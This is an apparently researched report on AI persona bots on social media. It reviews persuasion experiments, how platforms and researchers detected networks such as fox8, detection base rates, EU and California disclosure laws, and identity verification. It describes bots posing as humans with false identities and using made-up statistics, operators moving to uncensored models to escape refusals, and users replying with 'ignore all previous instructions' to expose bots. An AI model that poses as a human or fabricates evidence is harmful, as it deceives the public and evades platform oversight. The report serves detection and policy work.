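The evidence suggests that bots gain very little by studying their targets and tailoring arguments to them, though people often worry about this. In the Zurich experiment, where bots did this, the share of replies that earned deltas was 1.2 percentage points higher for personalised replies than for generic ones. With around 160 comments in each condition, the difference was about two deltas. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising arguments. All three used people's stated opinions, and two also used demographic details. The average gain was 0.43 points on their 100-point scale, and no method gained more than one point.

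In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) tested personalisation together with made-up statistics. They had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small hosted model, on subjects such as space tourism and drug imports. Each person had four debates, with the model using a different approach in each, and also read one argument by a human and one by the model. Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 7 before and after. The table shows how often those opinions moved in the intended direction.

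| Approach | Opinion moved as intended |
|---|---|
| Debate, no special strategy | 43% |
| Debate, made-up statistics allowed | 44% |
| Debate, tailored to the person | 34% |
| Debate, tailored and with made-up statistics | 51% |
| Text by a human | 32% |
| Text by the model | 46% |

Personal details alone seem to have made the model less persuasive, and made-up statistics alone made little difference. Timm and colleagues noticed that much of each tailored reply was sympathy for the person and a restatement of their view. Combining personal details with made-up statistics worked best, but each percentage has a margin of error of about 17 points, so even the gap between 51% and 32% could be due to chance.

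In the combined approach, three AI agents also discussed each reply before one of them wrote it, so the extra planning might explain any real improvement. The experiment is too small to establish that false statistics persuade people, and the much larger test with Llama found no benefit from making things up.

None of these controlled experiments tested the effect of a false identity, the most troubling feature of the Zurich bots. Participants in the large British study were talking to an AI, and a chatbot's claim to have survived an assault would hardly be credible.

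### Persuasion and reach

How persuasive a message is and how many people it reaches are different things. For a bot's reply in a public thread, the total effect on opinion is roughly

total change = V × r × d

where V is the number of people who see the reply, r is the share who actually read it and d is the average change in a reader's opinion. Experiments measure d when r is close to 1, because researchers recruit people and put the message in front of them. On X, a typical reply from the 686 accounts got several dozen views, and nobody knows r or d.

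The effects measured in conversations can't simply be applied to social platforms. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues talked to the model for nine minutes on average, although they could have stopped after two turns and still been paid. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, which puts the message's effect at about 7 points. That is still large, but these readers had signed up for a study that asked for their opinion straight afterwards. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

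A one-line reply also leaves out much of what makes AI persuasive. The largest effects came from conversations full of factual claims, where each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. A 300-character post has room for one or two claims. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, but experts who had practised against it could match it when it was limited to human writing speed and message length. Bots that write short replies lose the advantage of length, though they can still answer far more people than a canvasser can.

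A field experiment published in November 2026 shows that a chatbot's persuasiveness depends heavily on getting people to have the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because chatbots can't force anyone to have such a conversation.

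People who have been persuaded also may not pass the message on. Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts after talking with the model. Participants wrote noticeably different posts when the model had talked them out of a conspiracy theory, but its arguments for the theory had little effect on what people wrote.

Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, despite the striking results within them. The Zurich experiment is a partial exception, since its bots won deltas from real users who thought they were talking to people. But it took place on a forum where posters ask for counter-arguments, read the replies and can reward the best ones. Most people who come across a bot's reply under a post about an election or a hockey game have not asked for counter-arguments.

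The deltas also record only whether the person who wrote the post changed their mind. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of approval, so other readers evidently liked many of the comments, but nobody asked whether the comments had persuaded them. On X, most of the audience are bystanders like these. To test whether bots sway bystanders by making an opinion look common, researchers would have to show people whole threads, with and without the bots, and ask what they thought other people believed.

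## How platforms find and remove persona bots

Every bot has to log in to an account, and the platform can see that account even though it usually can't tell which model writes the posts or where the model runs. DiResta, who spent years analysing networks that platforms had removed, says a platform can learn an account's internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections to other accounts. None of this depends on the model, so switching from ChatGPT to a local model does not hide a network of bots from X.

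The switch to open-weight models deprives investigators of a model provider's records, which can include the operator's instructions. Outside researchers seldom have records from either the provider or the platform. They work mainly from public posts and profiles, so their published results probably understate what a platform could find with its own data.

### Fox8: found through ChatGPT's refusals

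For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched nearly seven months of Twitter posts for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 posts by 9,112 accounts, but most of the accounts were not bots. When they checked 100 of the accounts by hand, 76 appeared to belong to people quoting ChatGPT or sharing someone else's quotation.

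Some of the suspicious accounts, however, kept linking to the same three websites, which were made to look like news outlets and prompted visitors to install dubious software. One was fox8.news, which is unrelated to the real news site fox8.com. Yang and Menczer searched for links to the three sites and identified 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and many posted stolen selfies.

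The wording of 1,205 of the accounts' recent posts showed that a language model had written them. In 81% of these, the model refused to write something harmful. Another 12% were replies to requests it couldn't carry out, such as opening a particular tweet. Some of the posts named OpenAI, so the model was very probably ChatGPT, which had few rivals in early 2023.

Refusal training had accidentally made bots easier to detect, because they posted the model's refusals. An uncensored model would have produced few such refusals, and Yang and Menczer expected operators to switch to models without safeguards. The operator of the 686 accounts did so a year later, but those bots leaked the name Dolphin and notes about their instructions instead.

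The connections between the fox8 accounts were also unusual. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas real users' follower counts vary widely. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group whose members had also posted the ChatGPT phrase. Menczer later wrote in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* that the bots had gained significant numbers of followers and influence. That seems overstated, since they averaged 74 followers each, about 14 of them other fox8 bots.

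Software that judged the accounts one at a time failed to detect the fox8 bots. Botometer, a bot detector that examines more than 1,000 features of an account, rated nearly all of them as human. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, gave near-zero scores for AI authorship even to posts that contained ChatGPT's refusals. Newer detectors may do better, but they still have little text to analyze in a post of one or two sentences.

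### The network that disagreed with itself

The pro-Trump network that Alethea investigated in 2025 accidentally posted very little text that gave it away, apart from the error message that matched one of Gemini's. Alethea found at least 400 accounts, which posted only replies and averaged about one a day each, a normal rate for a real user.

The accounts looked much stranger as a group than individually. Their operator had created most of them in same-day batches, when no major event was drawing new users to X. Some shared a profile picture. The accounts posted almost entirely on weekdays, mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time.

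Bot Blocker, a project that tracks bot networks, later counted more than 1,360 accounts and dated about 80% of them to September and October 2024, according to The Insider. So Alethea had probably missed hundreds of accounts that already existed. Bot Blocker also found that a quarter of the posts appeared at over 200 words a minute, too fast for a human typist. But a person can paste prepared text that quickly, so speed alone doesn't prove that software posted them.

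Older bot networks often posted identical messages, known as copypasta, which software can easily match. Language models vary their wording by default. In this network, many replies praised the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, as "honest" and "transparent", but in different sentences. Alethea calls this PromptPasta and reports that it made the wider network harder for Alethea's software to detect.

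The accounts also contradicted one another, and some contradicted themselves. In May and June 2025, about 140 of them called for the release of government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and many praised Attorney General Pam Bondi for promising it. On 7 July, the Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list". After a pause, some of the accounts defended the decision while others attacked Bondi and Trump. One account that had praised Bondi later alleged a cover-up. Another both praised and condemned the television presenter Rachel Maddow.

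Alethea thinks the models were reflecting the public mood instead of following a script. The latest news wouldn't be in a model's training data, but the posts it was answering could have supplied it. If the instructions gave no position on Epstein, the model may have produced replies that agreed with whichever post it was given. Alternatively, an operator might have given some accounts new instructions. The posts alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

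Olejnik suggests almost the opposite signal, that excessive consistency across different subjects may indicate automation, because his local models kept to their characters so steadily. He did not test this on real accounts or measure how consistent people are. Looking for consistency would have missed the account that changed its mind about Maddow, and it might flag a retired activist who has posted about one cause in the same tone for ten years.

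The table compares the signals in the two networks and in the 686 accounts from 2024.

| Signal | Fox8 (2023) | 686 accounts (2024) | Pro-Trump network (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked text | 1,205 posts, mostly refusals | Many posts, some naming Dolphin | At least one error message |
| Account creation | Mostly over seven years old | Steady over nearly eight months | Mostly in batches |
| Posting rhythm | Similar mix of posts, replies and reposts in each account | Replies only, about one or two a day | Replies only, mostly in office hours |
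| Coordination | Followed each other and linked to the same sites | Attacked the same candidates in the same periods | Praised the same people in the same terms |
| Constancy of character | Not measured | Conservative in the published examples | Some accounts reversed their views |

Creation dates would have helped to expose the 2025 network but not fox8, and leaked text was far more useful against fox8. Coordination is the only signal that is clear in all three. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, likewise argue that investigators should study how accounts behave together over time, because each post and account may look ordinary. Their evidence comes from a simulated platform with up to 100,000 agents, which measures how a campaign reaches and influences simulated users. The real networks support the argument better because the simulation doesn't measure how well anyone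 detects the campaign.

Real people can coordinate for innocent reasons. Volunteers for a candidate may create accounts on the same day, follow one another and repeat the same slogans. An investigator who mistakes them for bots could remove the whole group at once.

### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. The company, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, described 200 of them as a possible threat to honest debate over AI and energy in the United States. These accounts blamed data centres for high electricity prices and strain on the grid. Some of the posts included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X did not name a model or say whether AI had also written the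 text.

The 200 accounts made up 0.1% of the farm. DiResta asks what the other 199,800 did, and whether the posts about data centres were a separate campaign or one theme in a larger spam operation. X did not name the accounts or their operator, so outsiders can't check the Chinese origin or find out how many real people X caught by mistake.

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed a small part of the operation. He took an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

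Those accounts probably had no audience because X suspended them early, which would mean its detection worked well. But Linvill found 59 accounts by searching for one hashtag, which would miss any that didn't use it. The other 140 or so may have lasted longer.

The announcement got 3.2 million views, which gave the bots far more attention than they had attracted themselves. It could also mislead people about the opposition to data centres, which is mostly genuine. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area.

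Nearly three months earlier, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had described what looks like part of the same operation. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote instructions in Chinese and asked for posts in which they posed as Americans. OpenAI thinks the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. TechSpot noticed that at least two images in X's announcement had also appeared in OpenAI's report, so ChatGPT probably produced some of the material.

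OpenAI had this evidence only because the operators used its service. This operation, fox8 and the 2025 network show no sign of having used an uncensored model.

Companies and researchers used to share more of what they found. In October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six fake networks from China and Iran. DiResta's team found that 84% of the networks' 705,864 tweets got no likes. By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the industry's information-sharing arrangements, and her team found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had identified as part of influence networks. Researchers have also lost the free access to Twitter data that made the fox8 study possible.

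### Asking a suspected bot for a recipe

Users can try to expose a bot by replying to it. DW reported that during the 2024 American election campaign, some users typed "ignore all previous instructions" followed by a new request. If the bot's software passes the reply to the model, the model may follow the user's instruction instead of the operator's.

In *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) of the University of Bristol defend replying to suspected bots with instructions meant to override their prompts as a peaceful way to resist manipulation. They argue that this lets everyone in the thread see that an apparent supporter of a cause is a machine, without removing anyone's speech. If the account belongs to a person, they think the worst result is a confused reply.

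They present an argument rather than an experiment. Their main example is a widely shared screenshot in which an account that had posted Russian propaganda answers such a message with a cupcake recipe. They acknowledge that the screenshot is unverified and call for research on how well the method works.

A reply that breaks character is weaker evidence of a bot than Day and colleagues think, because a person might post a cupcake recipe as a joke. They do recognise that people may wrongly conclude a bot is human when it resists the instruction. This mistake should become more common as developers train models to give the system prompt priority over later messages. The test is also useless against bots that never answer, such as the 686 accounts, which ignored everyone who responded to them.

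False accusations may do more harm than Day and colleagues acknowledge. 4chan users kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher switched his off, and people who expect such accusations may stop posting. Even a correct accusation exposes only one account, and the platform still has to remove it. Day and colleagues accept that the practice can't replace action by platforms or governments.

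### Why a good detector can flag mostly people

A platform that wants to ban bots automatically has to consider how rare they are. Suppose it has a million accounts, of which 1% are bots, and a detector that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of people. The detector will flag

10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500 bots

990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800 people

Only 32% of the flagged accounts are bots, even though the detector classifies 98% of all accounts correctly. Genuine accounts outnumber bots 99 to 1, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of them. The next table shows the same detector's results for a million accounts with different shares of bots.

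| Bots among all accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

Researchers often test detectors on collections that are half bots, which makes the detectors look much better than they would on a real platform. For example, Yang and Menczer tested OpenAI's text classifier on the fox8 bots and an equal number of people. They averaged the classifier's scores for each account and chose the threshold that best separated the two groups. With that threshold, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.84, on a common measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

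The classifier flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, or 41%, as bots. When researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious, and they couldn't definitely attribute even those to AI. Many of the accounts had only one or two very short posts to analyse. The classifier gave "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60, when the threshold for a bot was 52.7.

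Automatic bans in the example would remove 95% of the bots, but also 19,800 people. For 99 out of 100 bans to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 96 people, or roughly one in 10,000, which is about 200 times lower than an error rate of 2%.

Moderators could review the flagged accounts instead. At five minutes each, checking 29,300 accounts would take about 2,400 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work for one person. A large platform could afford that, but the moderators would make mistakes too. Yang and Menczer found that even experts could not easily recognise a fox8 bot by looking at a single account.

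Looking for groups first makes the detector much more useful. Among accounts created on the same day that praise the same official in similar words, perhaps half are bots. Of the accounts the same detector flagged in such a group, 98% would then be bots. A platform could reserve bans for these groups and respond to weaker evidence with something easier to reverse, such as temporarily limiting how widely an account's posts spread.

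### Disclosure laws

Laws can also require bots to identify themselves. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this in some cases since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service, from deployers, who use them. *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists four duties. One covers emotion recognition and biometric systems, and the other three could apply to persona bots.

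| Duty | Who must comply | Relevance to persona bots |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Covers bots that pose as humans in conversation |
| Mark generated content so that software can recognise it | Providers of generative systems | Could help platforms, if the mark survives in the post |
| Disclose deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest | Deployers | Covers fake news articles and perhaps political posts |

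Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 50 Transparency Obligations for Providers and Deployers of Certain AI Systems*. A bot that pretends to be a nurse would be unlikely to qualify for this exception. The duty to disclose AI text does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

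Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 got extra time, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Breaching Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is older and narrower. As enacted, it bans using a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It does not cover abuse unrelated to sales or elections. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law applies to the person who uses the bot and places no duty on the platform. Larry Norden's remark to NBC in 2024 that no law required bots to identify themselves was too broad, although it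 was true of federal law. The 686 accounts' posts about the presidential election might have broken the California law if people there saw them.

These laws are hard to enforce against an anonymous person running a local model. A regulator must first identify the operator. It could ask the provider of a hosted model for payment details and logs, but with a local model it depends largely on the platform's login data, which may lead only to a rented server or another country. The AI Act also excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, so a hobbyist might argue that the duty to disclose AI text does not apply.

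Watermarking has a similar weakness. The provider of an open-weight model can build a watermark into its output, but Yang and Menczer point out that malicious users may remove it. Most uncensored models also reach the public through a few accounts that repackage other people's work, so some copies may no longer produce the watermark.

Identifying the operator may not be enough to stop an influence operation. CopyCop kept publishing after the EU sanctioned its operator, Dougan, by name. Disclosure laws are more likely to affect businesses with a reputation and assets to lose, such as a political consultancy that runs bots for clients. They also give honest developers a common rule to follow.

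### Verification and anonymity

Platforms could make fake accounts harder to create by checking who is behind them. X's paid blue checkmark doesn't reliably show who runs an account, because bot operators can buy it like anyone else. The Insider reports that 15 accounts in a bot network linked to Vietnam had the checkmark.

Checking official identity documents would be a bigger obstacle. The operator of the 686 accounts would have needed 686 convincing identities, and the platform would have had a name to give investigators. But criminals can steal identities, and people can lend or rent out their accounts. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues describe "cyborg propaganda", in which people publish centrally produced AI content through their own accounts. These people could all pass an identity check.

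Requiring users to verify their identity would seriously harm people who don't run bots. Dissidents, people with stigmatised illnesses and employees who report wrongdoing often have good reasons to hide their names, as the women Florence stalked would have had. A platform can let verified users post under invented names, but it then holds a record linking each name to a real person, which hackers could steal or a government could demand.

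X tried a less intrusive approach with a feature that shows where an account is based. According to The Insider, it revealed that seven accounts supposedly belonging to Frenchmen in the United States, all aged 40 or 41, were based in Thailand. The feature doesn't require an identity document, but it can show the wrong location when someone uses a virtual private network. It could also endanger exiles by revealing to a hostile government which country they live in.

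Identity checks for all users seem out of proportion to the harm measured so far, since most of these bots reached very few people. Checking only suspicious accounts would be fairer. In the earlier example, 29,300 users would have to prove that they were human, and the 19,800 real people among them would face an inconvenience instead of a ban. An outside service could confirm that they were human without giving the platform their names. Some people would still refuse or lack the right documents, so they would need another way to appeal.

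Yang and Menczer mention a different trigger, in which a platform challenges an account before showing its post to a large audience. This would not affect most users and could stop a false story from spreading widely. It would have done little about the 686 accounts, because their posts typically got only a few dozen views.
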